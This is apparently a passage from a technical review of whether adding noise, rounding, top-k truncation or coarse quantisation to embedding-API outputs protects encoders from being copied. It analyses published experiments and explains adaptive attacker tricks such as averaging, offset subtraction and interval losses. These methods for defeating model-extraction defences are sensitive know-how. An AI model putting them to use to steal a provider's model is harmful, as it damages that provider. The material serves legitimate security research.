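The squared-error result describes an average over unlimited noise samples, and an attacker with few queries may be far from it. Suppose the attacker uses a free public encoder that produces 512 features and trains only a linear layer on top to predict each value of the stolen embedding. For linear regression with $p$ weights and $N$ examples, the share of the noise variance that ends up in the fitted values is about $p/N$. Here $p$ is 512, so the share is about 20% with 2,500 queries and 1% with 50,000. A full neural network has no such simple formula, but one flexible enough to memorise each noisy embedding will copy some of the noise.

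*Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) describes the effect of finite data on image restoration as a slight drop in performance. Lehtinen and colleagues measured one case with a training set of only 860 computer-generated scenes. After 2,000 passes through the data, the network trained on noisy targets scored 0.5 decibels lower than the one trained on clean targets, and it needed about twice as many passes to reach the same score.

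Some shortcuts that save queries also leave the attacker with fewer noisy embeddings to average. The attack on Clarifai used one saved embedding as the training target for many distorted versions of a photograph. If that embedding is noisy, every version's target has the same error, and training on more versions doesn't cancel it.

Noise whose mean isn't zero shifts the values the attacker's copy learns. If the service adds the same offset to every embedding, the copy learns the offset too, but this doesn't hurt the attacker because a downstream classifier can subtract it. Offsets can also arise by accident. Suppose the service in the stop-sign example clips noisy values to between −1 and +1. The average for stop signs falls from 1 to about 0.61, and the average for no-entry signs rises from −1 to about −0.61. The copy learns the wrong values but can still tell the signs apart. Lehtinen and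 colleagues found the same effect in images. Clipping very bright pixels or compressing the brightness scale shifted the average, and compressing the targets made restored pictures visibly too dark.

An offset that varies with the input could do more damage, but the copy would still learn the average vector that the service returns for each input. Honest users receive that same distorted vector plus noise. To benefit, the provider needs a distortion that substantially degrades a copy but that downstream classifiers can tolerate, and random noise doesn't provide one.

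The derivation requires only that the noise average zero for each input, so it still holds when the noise is larger for some photographs than for others. Lehtinen and colleagues tested this with noise whose size depends on the brightness of the pixel, the dominant kind in photographs. Training gave 30.59 decibels with clean targets and 30.57 with noisy ones.

Minimising squared error leads to the mean of the noisy values, while minimising absolute error leads to their median. For noise that is symmetric around zero the two are equal, so the plain distance that Liu and colleagues used in their attack should also lead to the clean embedding. With lopsided noise they differ, and an attacker who knows the kind of noise can choose a loss that suits it. When Lehtinen and colleagues replaced random pixels with random colours, squared error pulled the restored pictures towards grey, while absolute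 error worked well as long as fewer than half the pixels were affected.

The derivation doesn't cover contrastive losses, which often rescale all vectors to the same length before comparing them. Rescaling changes the average noisy vector, but if the noise is equally likely to point in any direction, the average still points the same way as the clean vector. Attacks that use contrastive losses may therefore also withstand noise, though this argument doesn't prove it.

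The most serious objection is that users can average out the noise too. An embedding has hundreds of values, and several may carry the same information. If four values are all +1 for stop signs and −1 for no-entry signs, each with its own noise, averaging them cuts the user's error rate from 16% to 2.3%. With nine such values, it falls to about 0.1%. This takes her no extra effort, because a linear downstream classifier learns to do it from the training data. The finding that extra inputs leave the shrinkage unchanged still holds, because it concerns inputs that each contribute something different.

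Noise that looks large compared with any single output value may barely affect honest users. This could partly explain why, in a simple test by Dziedzic and colleagues, noise reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copy more than it reduced honest users' accuracy. The researchers concluded that the effect depends heavily on what the attacker and the user are each training their models to do.

The provider can block this kind of averaging by adding the same noise to all nine values, which returns the user to a 16% error rate. But the attacker's average over 100 photographs is as accurate as before.

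If the service adds new noise each time, a user can also pay to send each photograph several times and average the results. In the one-value example, sending every photograph four times cuts her errors to 2.3%, but it quadruples her bill for as long as she uses the service. If she has enough photographs, she could instead copy the encoder, as an attacker would, by training her own network to predict each photograph's average embedding, and then use that network's noise-free output.

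## What happened when researchers added noise to embeddings?

In the published tests of zero-mean noise that measured accuracy for both honest users and the attacker's copy, users lost about as much as the copy, or more. In one experiment, however, Dziedzic and colleagues used noise with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the copy lost 9.4 points while users lost only 1.4. An attacker who adjusted to this defence could probably recover most of the lost accuracy, but the researchers didn't test this.

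### The same experiment with two kinds of noise

Dziedzic and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the embeddings the service returned. The attacker sent the service 9,000 CIFAR10 test images, trained a surrogate encoder on the noisy embeddings with squared-error loss, and added a linear layer to classify CIFAR10 images. The honest user trained a small two-layer network on noisy embeddings for the same task.

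The researchers ran the test with noise of mean 0 and mean 10. Adding mean-10 noise is the same as adding 10 to every value in the embedding and then adding zero-mean noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | User accuracy, mean 0 | Copy accuracy, mean 0 | User accuracy, mean 10 | Copy accuracy, mean 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.3% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 63.9% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 56.9% |
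| 2 | 67.2% | 66.5% | 67.9% | 56.8% |
| 3 | 65.0% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 56.9% |
| 4 | 63.1% | 63.4% | 62.2% | 55.8% |

With zero-mean noise, the user's accuracy and the copy's accuracy never differ by more than 0.9 points. At a standard deviation of 4, the user loses 3.6 points and the copy loses 2.9, so the provider makes the service slightly worse and gains nothing.

The noise hurt the user less, and the attacker more, than we would expect from the averaging argument alone, probably because the user had many values in each embedding and the attacker had few embeddings to average over. Dziedzic and colleagues don't say which encoder they used in this test, but the small encoders in their paper return 512 values.

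The figures have no error bars and look unsteady. In three of the four columns, accuracy is higher at a standard deviation of 2 than at 1, by up to 3.3 points. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that noise can slightly raise accuracy by acting as a regulariser, which discourages a classifier from relying on accidental details of its training data. That might explain a gain over clean embeddings, but not why accuracy drops at 1 and recovers at 2. Chance variation between training runs is a simpler explanation. If that variation is two or three points, it is nearly as large as the whole decline under zero-mean noise. There is therefore no sign in these figures that zero-mean noise hurts the copy more than the user, but they aren't enough to establish that it hurts the user more.

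Dziedzic and colleagues describe the results more favourably in the paper's main text, writing that noise lowered the copy's performance by up to 10% and legitimate users' by around 1% to 2%. Only the mean-10 results come close to that description, and even there users lost 3.1 and 4.9 points at the two highest noise levels. With zero-mean noise, the copy never lost more than 2.9 points.

The researchers also write that increasing the noise harms the attacker while the user's accuracy stays relatively constant. Even the mean-10 results don't support this once some noise is present. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 4 lowered the user's accuracy by 3.5 points and the accuracy of the attacker's copy by only 1.1.

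### Why a mean of 10 hurt the copy

Simple random noise gave its best result in the mean-10 experiment. At a standard deviation of 2, the user scored 67.9% and the copy 56.8%, a gap of 11.1 points. That gap would help a provider if it held against a determined attacker.

Nearly all of the copy's drop in accuracy occurs when the noise rises from 0 to 1, and further noise hardly changes it. The constant offset of 10 is therefore a more likely cause than the random part. A row with the offset and no random noise would show whether this is right, and the first row of the mean-10 columns should be that row. But its copy accuracy is 66.3%, exactly as in the zero-mean experiment, so it probably comes from a test with no perturbation.

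The first reading seems better than the literal one, in which the row shows that an offset of 10 did no harm. If the literal reading were right, the offset alone would not lower the copy's score and zero-mean noise alone would lower it by 1.5 points, yet the two together would lower it by 9.4, which is hard to explain.

The offset is the same for every image, so a downstream classifier can subtract it. In theory, the offset should be harmless, and the copy's loss must come from something that went wrong in practice.

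One possible explanation is slow training. At the start, an offset of 10 contributes about $10^2 = 100$ to the squared error of each value, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 contributes about 1. The surrogate therefore spends its early training raising all its outputs, before it learns much about how images differ. Dziedzic and colleagues trained their surrogates with Adam, a standard method that changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, and they started with a learning rate of 0.0001. At that rate, raising a single constant term by 10 would take about 100,000 steps, or over 700 passes through the data with 9,000 images in batches of 64. A network can raise its outputs faster by changing many weights together, but it needs those same weights to tell images apart.

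The way the researchers measured the copy may also have contributed. They tuned the linear layer's training settings on the original encoder and kept them fixed for the copies. A linear layer learns more slowly when all its inputs share a large constant, so settings that suit ordinary embeddings may work poorly on shifted ones. The honest user also received shifted embeddings but trained a two-layer network on them, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between the two classifiers.

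Both explanations are conjectures, but the attacker doesn't need to know which is right, because he can remove the offset before training. Suppose the service returns

$$r_i = v_i + c + n_i$$

for image $i$, where $v_i$ is the clean embedding, $c$ the offset and $n_i$ zero-mean noise. The attacker averages all the vectors he has received and subtracts the average $\bar r$ from each:

$$r_i - \bar r = (v_i - \bar v) + (n_i - \bar n)$$

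Subtracting the average returned embedding removes the offset, so the attacker doesn't need to know that it was 10. With 9,000 queries and noise of standard deviation 1, the average noise $\bar n$ has a standard deviation of only about 0.01 per value. The subtraction also removes the average clean embedding $\bar v$, but this is a constant that a downstream classifier can absorb. If the attacker's surrogate can't output negative numbers, which is true of many image encoders, he can add a linear layer at the end.

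Once the attacker removes the offset, his copy should perform about as well as the one in the zero-mean experiment, which reached 64.8% accuracy at a standard deviation of 1. The user's accuracy with the offset was 65.7%, so the provider's advantage would shrink from 8.8 points to about one. A larger offset would be just as easy to remove, and so would a secret one with a different number for each position in the embedding.

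This is an inference from the algebra and the zero-mean results, since Dziedzic and colleagues tested only an attacker who did not adapt. They acknowledge this, and add that a provider would have to tune the noise to its situation and might need further assumptions about attackers. The experiment shows that an offset can hinder an attacker who trains on whatever the service returns, but it gives little reason to expect protection against one who first checks the average of the data.

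### Heavier noise

Sha and colleagues tested noise levels up to one that made the service useless. They trained the encoder, a small ResNet model called ResNet18, on CIFAR10 with SimCLR. The attacker queried it with STL10 photographs, and the downstream task was also to classify STL10 photographs. The noise had zero mean, and their "noise level" is its standard deviation.

| Noise level | User accuracy | Copy accuracy |
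|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 41.0% |

STL10 has ten classes, so the user's accuracy at level 10 is no better than chance. The copy's accuracy has fallen by 32 points but is still four times chance. Sha and colleagues also plotted results for levels in between, and concluded that none of the perturbations they tried gave a good trade-off between stopping the attack and keeping the encoder useful.

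A copy that scores 41% is of little use to the attacker, who could probably do better by training an encoder on the same photographs without querying the service. Noise this heavy does prevent useful theft, but only because it also makes the service useless.

The standard deviations in the two papers aren't directly comparable because neither team reports the typical size of the clean values. A standard deviation of 4 is large if those values lie between 0 and 1 but small if they run into the hundreds. The tasks also differ: CIFAR10 has 50,000 labelled training images and STL10 has 5,000, so a user working with STL10 has less data from which to learn which noisy values are still informative.

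The surviving 41% may be partly due to the attack method. Sha and colleagues used their contrastive method, Cont-Steal, which makes a new distorted version of every image in each pass through the data and sends it to the service. The attacker therefore collects many noisy embeddings of each scene, which is close to ideal for averaging out the noise. Sha and colleagues don't give the number of queries for the noise test. Elsewhere they put the query cost of an attack at $10, or 10,000 queries at their assumed price, but the procedure they describe would often need far more. In a later comparison, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, counted 250,000 queries for 2,500 images over 100 passes. At Clarifai's old price, that would cost $800, compared with $8 for querying each image once. An attacker with the smaller budget might have achieved much less than 41% at noise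 level 10.

### An attack that averages by design

Wu and colleagues developed a cheaper attack that cuts and distorts each image in ten ways, sends all ten versions to the service, and uses the average of the ten embeddings as the training target. They used the average because the embedding of one distorted version can be unrepresentative of the image, and the mean of several is a steadier target. Averaging ten embeddings also reduces independent noise to about a third of its size.

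Their default attack used 2,500 images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, which meant 25,000 queries. They tested it against zero-mean noise on a ResNet18 encoder trained on CIFAR10, with CIFAR10 as the downstream task. They report that noise weakened the attack but reduced the encoder's usefulness more. The size of the difference is less clear because they show the accuracies only as curves on a graph, but the direction agrees with Sha and colleagues' result.

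Another of their experiments helps to answer whether an attacker should spend his money on repeated queries or on new images. With a fixed budget of 2,500 queries and no noise, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 depended heavily on how they divided it:

| Images | Versions of each image | Copy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 65.38% |
| 625 | 4 | 67.07% |
| 1,250 | 2 | 71.44% |
| 2,500 | 1 | 76.36% |

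New images were clearly a better use of the attacker's money than more versions of the same images. Heavy noise might narrow the difference, because repetition then has an extra benefit, but Wu and colleagues didn't run this comparison with noise. An attacker with enough money can do both, and ten versions of each of the 2,500 images brought the copy to 78.50%.

### A later test that left out the user

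A brief search for tests from 2025 and 2026 found one more measurement of random noise against encoder copying, in *BESA*. It found no repeat on a larger encoder. The *BESA* researchers added zero-mean noise with a variance of 0.2 (a standard deviation of about 0.45) to embeddings from ResNet34 and VGG16 encoders. Theirs is the only known noise test to go beyond ResNets, since VGG16 is a different, older kind of image network. They averaged their results over ten runs, which the earlier teams don't report doing for their noise tests.

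The experiment doesn't show whether noise is a good defence. The researchers report how accurate the copied encoders were when noise was added, but not how accurate the service was for customers, or how accurate copies made from clean embeddings were in the same setting. On CIFAR10, for example, copies made with three existing attacks reached between 62.33% and 65.94% accuracy under noise. Without the missing figures, we can't tell how much, if at all, the noise reduced accuracy for the copies or for customers.

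The accuracy of the copy depended heavily on the attack. On handwritten digits, under the same noise, the weakest of the three attacks produced a copy with 75.38% accuracy and the strongest produced one with 91.25%. A provider that tested its noise against the weakest attack would badly overestimate its protection. Accuracy rose further when the attacker first trained a network to remove the noise from the embeddings.

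Averaging over ten runs should make these figures steadier than the others, but a second set of results in the same paper casts some doubt on that. Both sets cover the same three attacks on noisy embeddings without the cleaning step. On ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, the attack that was weakest on handwritten digits scores 69.34% in the first set and 52.63% in the second. The researchers don't explain the difference. They may have changed the noise level, but if they didn't, differences of a few points between attacks mean little.

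### Larger encoders and harder tasks

Attackers can copy larger encoders when the embeddings have no added noise. Liu and colleagues copied CLIP's image encoder and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and their copies reached at least 93% of the original's accuracy on each of four tasks. Wu and colleagues attacked encoders of the same two kinds, and Sha and colleagues attacked CLIP and two other large models. None of the three groups repeated those attacks with random noise added to the embeddings.

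Noise has had some success in protecting a larger model, but against a different attack. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) describes tests on Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The attacker tries to work out the width of the model's internal layers, not to train a copy. The researchers present noise as a defense and report little loss in the model's ability to predict text. Finding an exact width depends on precise mathematical relations between outputs, which modest noise can blur. A surrogate encoder only needs to be approximately right, so the result doesn't apply to encoder copying.

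It isn't obvious which way a larger encoder would change the outcome for honest users. Suppose that two classes have typical embeddings a distance $D$ apart, and that the service adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each value. If all photographs in a class had the same clean embedding, the best possible classifier would make errors at the rate

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right)$$

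where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If four times as many values carry the difference between the classes, each as strongly as before, $D$ doubles. A user of 2,048-value embeddings might therefore tolerate more noise than a user of the 512-value embeddings that small encoders return.

Noise causes more errors on harder tasks, where the classes are closer together. When the distance $D$ between two classes is six times $\sigma$, the error rate is 0.13%. When the classes are only a third as far apart, the same noise causes errors on 16% of photographs. A customer who distinguishes cats from lorries may therefore hardly notice noise that ruins the results of a customer who distinguishes similar species of bird.

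The tests that measured both accuracies used only easy downstream tasks, CIFAR10 and STL10. Each dataset has ten classes of everyday animals and vehicles, and the two share nine of them. Customers who need to make finer distinctions would probably lose more accuracy than the users in these tests did at the same noise level. The attacker may also find fine distinctions harder to copy from noisy embeddings, and no one has measured whether the customers or the attacker would lose more.

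## Do rounding and dropping small values protect an encoder?

Rounding and top-k have protected encoders poorly in published tests, even though they have an advantage over random noise. They always turn the same embedding into the same altered vector, so an attacker can't average the change away by repeating a query. Mild settings made little difference to honest users or attackers, and harsher ones usually reduced users' accuracy more than that of the attacker's copy. The clear exceptions were settings so severe that users got most of their answers wrong.

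### How coarse is one decimal?

The damage rounding does to an embedding depends on the rounding step (the gap between neighbouring values the service can return) relative to the typical size of the embedding's values. Rounding to one decimal barely changes an embedding whose values are in the tens, but it erases most of an embedding whose values are a few hundredths.

In an embedding of 1,536 values scaled to length 1, the squares of the values add up to 1, so a typical value has a size of $1/\sqrt{1{,}536} \approx 0.026$. We assume the values are roughly normally distributed around zero. We can measure how much rounding changes the embedding by the cosine similarity between the rounded vector and the original, which is the sum of the products of their matching values, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

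With two decimals, the step is 0.01 and each error lies between −0.005 and +0.005. The average squared error is $0.01^2/12 \approx 0.0000083$, which adds up to about 0.0128 over 1,536 values. These errors are almost unrelated to the values themselves, so they make the vector slightly longer without changing its overlap with the original:

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.0128}} \approx 0.99$$

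With one decimal, every value smaller than 0.05 in size becomes zero. That threshold is 1.96 standard deviations, so about 95% of the values disappear. The remaining 77 or so become +0.1 or −0.1, and their original sizes average about 0.06:

$$\cos \approx \frac{77 \times 0.1 \times 0.06}{0.1 \times \sqrt{77}} \approx \frac{0.46}{0.88} \approx 0.52$$

The service could instead return only the sign of each value, +1 or −1. The average size of a normally distributed value is about 0.80 standard deviations, or 0.0204 here:

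$$\cos \approx \frac{1{,}536 \times 0.0204}{\sqrt{1{,}536}} \approx \frac{31.3}{39.2} \approx 0.80$$

Keeping only the signs therefore preserves the direction much better than rounding to one decimal does. Rounding allows three values, but the service returns zero 95% of the time.

| Output | Rounding step | Values returned as zero | Cosine similarity with the original | Average information per value |
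|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per value | 0.0008 | 1% | above 0.999 | 7 bits |
| Two decimals | 0.01 | 16% | 0.99 | 3.4 bits |
| One decimal | 0.1 | 95% | 0.52 | 0.34 bits |
| Signs only | – | none | 0.80 | 1 bit |

The first row assumes 256 levels spread evenly between −0.1 and +0.1, and the last column treats the values as independent of one another.

A provider can also choose a step between these, such as 0.05, which would leave a cosine similarity of about 0.87. Cutting off digits is harsher than rounding, because 0.099 becomes 0.0 instead of 0.1. If the service cut this embedding to one decimal, fewer than one value in 10,000 would stay nonzero, and most customers would receive only zeros.

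### What rounding did to users and copies

Liu and colleagues trained three small encoders, one each on STL10, CIFAR10 and Food101 (food photographs), and rounded their embeddings. The attacker queried the encoders with 2,500 to 5,250 ImageNet photographs and trained on the rounded vectors as if they were exact. The task was to recognise traffic signs.

| Decimals kept | STL10 encoder: user | STL10 encoder: copy | Food101 encoder: user | Food101 encoder: copy | CIFAR10 encoder: user | CIFAR10 encoder: copy |
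|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.97% | 74.57% | 79.69% | 78.12% | 80.67% | 79.43% |
| Three | 75.23% | 76.47% | 79.43% | 78.83% | 80.82% | 78.59% |
| Two | 74.62% | 75.69% | 79.28% | 78.08% | 80.50% | 79.08% |
| One | 66.25% | 75.10% | 70.13% | 78.73% | 72.87% | 77.05% |

Rounding to two or three decimals changes user accuracy by less than half a point. It changes copy accuracy by up to 1.9 points, but the largest change is a gain, so most of these changes are probably chance variation between training runs.

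When the provider rounds outputs to one decimal, users lose between 7.8 and 9.6 points. Two of the copies score slightly higher than they did without rounding, and the third loses 2.4 points. All three copies then score 4 to 9 points higher than the service they came from.

Liu and colleagues write that neither accuracy is sensitive to rounding and that the results are similar for one, two and three decimals. That is fair for the copies, but users' accuracy drops in the last row. The drop suggests that many of these encoders' values were not much larger than 0.1, since rounding to one decimal would hardly have affected larger ones.

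Sha and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both found that rounding had little effect on either users or copies. Both teams also tested a small encoder trained on CIFAR10, and they plotted the accuracies as curves. We would expect this result whenever the rounding step is small compared with the values. The results therefore confirm that mild rounding is no defence, but they don't show what coarser rounding would do.

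### Why a copy can beat the service

The service rounds every embedding it returns, but the attacker runs his copy without rounding. Leaving out the rounding helps him only if the copy has learned finer values than the rounded ones it was trained on. This can happen because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

Suppose one value of the clean embedding is 0.02 for one photograph and 0.04 for another. With a rounding step of 0.1, the service returns 0 for both, so an honest user can't use this value to tell them apart. But the attacker has queried many photographs similar to each of the two. If the clean values in these groups are spread around 0.02 and 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 7% of the first group and 31% of the second exceed 0.05 and are returned as 0.1. The average returned value is then 0.007 for the first group and 0.031 for the second.

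A network that can't follow every jump from 0 to 0.1 will output values close to these averages if it minimises squared error. It then gives different outputs for two photographs for which the service returned identical ones. Liu and colleagues instead used the plain distance between whole vectors, which should have much the same effect when hundreds of values contribute to it. Their attack also trains the surrogate to give nearly the same output for distorted versions of a photograph, which makes it even less likely to reproduce sudden jumps.

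This advantage has limits. If a value never exceeds half the rounding step for any photograph the attacker sends, he sees only zeros at that position and learns nothing about it. A flexible network trained on very many queries could also learn the jumps, and the copy would then be no better than the rounded service.

An adaptive attacker can avoid learning the jumps. If the service returned $r_i$ with a step of $s$, he knows that the clean value lies within $s/2$ of $r_i$. He can penalise only those outputs that fall outside this interval:

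$$\ell = \sum_i \max\!\left(0,\; \lvert f_s(x)_i - r_i \rvert - \tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2$$

The surrogate can then output any value that rounds to the right answer. Liu and colleagues tested only the ordinary attack, so a more careful attacker might do better than their figures suggest.

An honest user could use part of this trick by sending several slightly cropped versions of each photograph and averaging the rounded embeddings. Averaging would help because a value near a threshold would round up for some versions and down for others. But, as with noise, the user would have to pay for every version.

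### Keeping only the largest values

Top-k sets small values to zero and leaves the large ones unchanged. The cosine similarity between the result and the original is the square root of the kept values' share of the original's squared length. For 512 normally distributed values, keeping 100 gives a similarity of 0.80, and keeping 10 gives 0.38.

Liu and colleagues tested top-k on the same three encoders, each of which returns 512 values, again with traffic signs as the task:

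| Values kept | CIFAR10 encoder: user | CIFAR10 encoder: copy | STL10 encoder: user | STL10 encoder: copy | Food101 encoder: user | Food101 encoder: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 80.67% | 79.43% | 74.97% | 74.57% | 79.69% | 78.12% |
| 200 | 80.62% | 78.86% | 74.97% | 75.10% | 79.32% | 78.27% |
| 100 | 78.07% | 78.66% | 72.85% | 74.87% | 76.35% | 78.29% |
| 50 | 72.57% | 74.48% | 67.93% | 72.68% | 69.35% | 77.14% |
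| 30 | 68.24% | 69.49% | 60.99% | 69.77% | 62.91% | 75.84% |
| 10 | 56.59% | 61.39% | 48.67% | 63.44% | 47.40% | 61.30% |
| 5 | 47.77% | 51.59% | 41.06% | 47.76% | 36.36% | 28.16% |
| 1 | 26.28% | 21.06% | 18.59% | 17.58% | 16.65% | 17.58% |

Dropping 312 of the 512 values barely hurts users' results, perhaps because many of those values were close to zero. With 10 to 100 values kept, users always do worse than the copy. The gap is widest with 10 values kept from the STL10 encoder, where users get 48.67% and the copy gets 63.44%.

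Users probably suffer because the cut-off is abrupt. If the tenth-largest value is 0.51 and the eleventh is 0.50, the service returns the tenth exactly and replaces the eleventh with zero. A small change in lighting can reverse their order, so the service may return nonzero values in different positions for two similar photographs. The copy tends to smooth over such jumps, as it does with rounding.

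The result reverses in a few cases. With five values kept from the Food101 encoder, users score 36.36% and the copy 28.16%. With a single value, the copy falls behind by 5.2 points on the CIFAR10 encoder and by one point on the STL10 encoder. These cases don't fit Liu and colleagues' statement that the copy's accuracy is close to or above the users' for every value of $k$.

One possible reason is that the attacker had too few examples left. He sent the Food101 encoder 4,545 photographs, so with five values per answer he saw each of the 512 positions filled about 44 times on average. Some positions may have been filled only a handful of times, or never. But he sent the CIFAR10 encoder 2,500 photographs, or about 24 examples per position, and his copy of that encoder still beat the users with five values per answer, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. A single run may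 also have turned out badly.

In any case, no provider could sell a service at these settings. Milder settings fail too. An attacker who trained his own encoder on the same 2,500 photographs, without any queries, reached 71.40%. With 30 values kept, the copy of the CIFAR10 encoder scores 69.49% and users score 68.24%, both below that baseline, so there is no longer any reason to steal the encoder or to pay for it. With 50 values kept, users score just above the baseline, and the copy scores higher than they do.

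Charts from the other two teams show similar results. Sha and colleagues found that top-k reduced the attack's success more than noise or rounding did, but also severely limited the encoder's usefulness. Wu and colleagues report that lowering $k$ weakens the attack and badly damages the service.

The attacker in Liu and colleagues' test treated the missing values as true zeros. Each missing value must be smaller in magnitude than the smallest value the service returned, so the attacker could instead have penalised only outputs above that limit. This might improve the copies at low $k$, including those that fell behind.

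### Embeddings of 8 bits and 1 bit per value

Apart from any concern about theft, companies use coarse embeddings to save storage. If a company searches a million documents and stores each as a vector of 1,024 32-bit values, the vectors take up 4.1 gigabytes. Storing 8 bits per value cuts this to about 1 gigabyte, and storing only the signs cuts it to 0.13 gigabytes. Tateno (2026), in *HAKARI-Bench*, describes such compression as widely used in production. Mixedbread, a company that releases text encoders, claims that one of its own models is well suited to 1-bit embeddings, according to Ponel, Polignano and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*.

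Tateno's benchmark tests this more broadly, measuring how well compressed embeddings from 33 text encoders perform on 551 search tasks. The score is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results, and a perfect ranking gets 100.

| Embeddings used for the search | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | −1.95 |
| 8-bit, with the top 100 results re-ranked using full vectors | −0.09 |
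| 1-bit | −6.50 |
| 1-bit, with the top 100 results re-ranked using full vectors | −0.93 |

For scale, the best encoder in the benchmark scored 64.93 with full vectors, and BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, scored 50.24. A loss of 6.5 points is noticeable but less than half the gap between those scores.

The re-ranked figures would not apply to a provider that used 1-bit embeddings as a defence, because re-ranking needs the full vectors, which the provider would not return. Its customers would face the 6.5-point loss unless they re-ranked the results with another model. The losses may also be larger in practice, because Tateno's collections hold only about 1,000 to 10,000 documents each. Ponel and colleagues point out that the right document usually has closer rivals in a larger collection, so a small error is more likely to put them in the wrong order.

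Signs work for search even though their cosine similarity with the original vector is only about 0.80, because the search compares signs with signs. For values like those in the earlier example, two embeddings at an angle of $\theta$ degrees have different signs at a fraction $\theta/180$ of their positions, on average. At 60 degrees, about 512 of 1,536 signs differ, give or take about 18. Counting the differences therefore gives the angle to within about two degrees, which is enough to separate clearly related documents from unrelated ones.

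Ponel and colleagues looked beyond search. They tested four text encoders on 38 tasks and found that 8-bit embeddings cost at most 1.5 percentage points overall. The results for the model that Mixedbread recommends for 1-bit use show how much the loss depends on the task:

| Task | Performance kept with 8 bits | Performance kept with 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two texts match | 100% | 95% |
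| Rating how similar two sentences are | 99% | 93% |
| Grouping texts by topic | 100% | 79% |
| Classifying texts | 96% | 79% |
| Searching a collection | 100% | 49% |

The 1-bit column is too pessimistic. Ponel and colleagues packed each group of eight signs into a whole number from 0 to 255, and the benchmark treated it as an ordinary value. Changing the first sign in a group therefore moves the number by 128, while changing the last moves it by 1, although both signs matter equally. They warn that comparing the signs directly would probably do better. For search, Tateno's average loss of 6.5 points is the more useful guide, though it covers many models, not just this one.

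Classification's 4% loss with 8 bits is also larger than the rounding error would suggest, since 256 levels leave the vector almost unchanged. The scale of the numbers may explain the loss. The 8-bit values run from −128 to 127, and a classifier whose settings suit values of a few hundredths may train less well on numbers thousands of times larger. Ponel and colleagues don't test this explanation, but if it is right, a customer could recover most of the loss by rescaling the values.

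Providers can also use Matryoshka training to shorten embeddings with less damage than top-k. It teaches an encoder to put the most important information in the first positions, so a customer can cut off the end of the vector. Keeping the first 128 of 1,024 values, at 8 bits each, reduced the embedding to 1/32 of its original size and kept 94.4% of its performance on average. Unlike top-k, this method keeps the same positions for every photograph, so similar inputs still get similar vectors.

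### Can an attacker copy an encoder from single bits?

A coarse embedding that is useful to customers is probably useful to an attacker too. Suppose a customer reaches 75% accuracy with 1-bit embeddings. An attacker whose surrogate predicted every bit correctly could train the same downstream classifier on the predicted bits and also reach 75%. Rounding therefore can't make a perfect copy less accurate than the service. It can only make the bits harder to predict or increase the number of queries needed to learn them.

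A useful embedding can't be too hard to predict. To support search or classification, it must give similar codes to similar inputs, and neural networks are good at learning such functions. If a provider scrambled the codes so that changing one pixel changed half the bits, the encoder would be hard to copy but useless for finding similar pictures.

To train the copy, the attacker can treat every bit as a separate yes-or-no question. Let $b_i$ be the bit the service returned at position $i$, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and let $p_i$ be the surrogate's estimate of the probability that it is 1. The standard loss for such questions is

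$$L = -\sum_i \bigl[\, b_i \ln p_i + (1-b_i)\ln(1-p_i) \,\bigr]$$

Each photograph provides 1,536 of these bits at once. The trained surrogate returns probabilities, which are finer than the bits it learned from. If a clean value is near zero, its bit will differ among similar photographs and $p_i$ should be near 0.5, while for a large positive value $p_i$ should be close to 1. The surrogate might therefore recover some of the detail that the service removed and outperform the service, as the surrogates did with one-decimal rounding.

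A brief search found no direct test of this argument, such as an experiment that trained a surrogate encoder on 1-bit embeddings and compared its accuracy with the accuracy honest users get. The nearest result, *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025), describes an attack on systems that turn images into binary codes for fast search. The attack tries to reconstruct the kind of images a model was trained on, so the paper doesn't show whether an attacker could copy the encoder.

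The top-k results make it plausible that an attacker could copy an encoder from 1-bit embeddings. When the service keeps 50 of 512 values, its answer holds at most about 1,830 bits, roughly 230 for the positions and 1,600 for the values. A 1-bit embedding of 1,536 values holds nearly as much. Using these 50-value answers, the copy of the CIFAR10 encoder reached 74.48%, three points more than the attacker could get without querying the service. Fifty exact values may be more or less useful for training a surrogate than 1,536 signs, so the results don't show how well copying from single bits would work.

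## Can a perturbation be designed to hurt only the attacker?

Random noise, rounding and top-k all change an embedding in ways that don't depend on how an attacker will train on it. A provider could instead calculate which change would most damage a copy, and return the embedding with that change. This has worked fairly well on classifiers, partly because the provider can check that the customer still gets the right label. When Liu and colleagues tried it on three encoders, it usually hurt users about as much as the copy, although on one encoder the copy lost eight points while users lost nothing.

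### Misdirecting the copy of a classifier

An attacker trains a copy of the encoder in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes a gradient, which gives the direction of change in the copy's weights that reduces the loss fastest. The service's outputs are the targets in that loss, so perturbing them changes the step's direction.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, built a defence for classifiers on this fact. Let $y$ be the true confidence scores for a query and $\tilde y$ the scores the service returns. With the usual loss for classifiers, the attacker's step with the true scores is $u$ and his step with the altered scores is $a$:

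$$u = G^{\top} y \qquad\qquad a = G^{\top}\tilde y$$

Each row of $G$ is the direction in which moving the copy's weights raises its score for one class. The provider chooses the $\tilde y$ that maximizes the angle between $a$ and $u$, within a limit on the total change in the scores.

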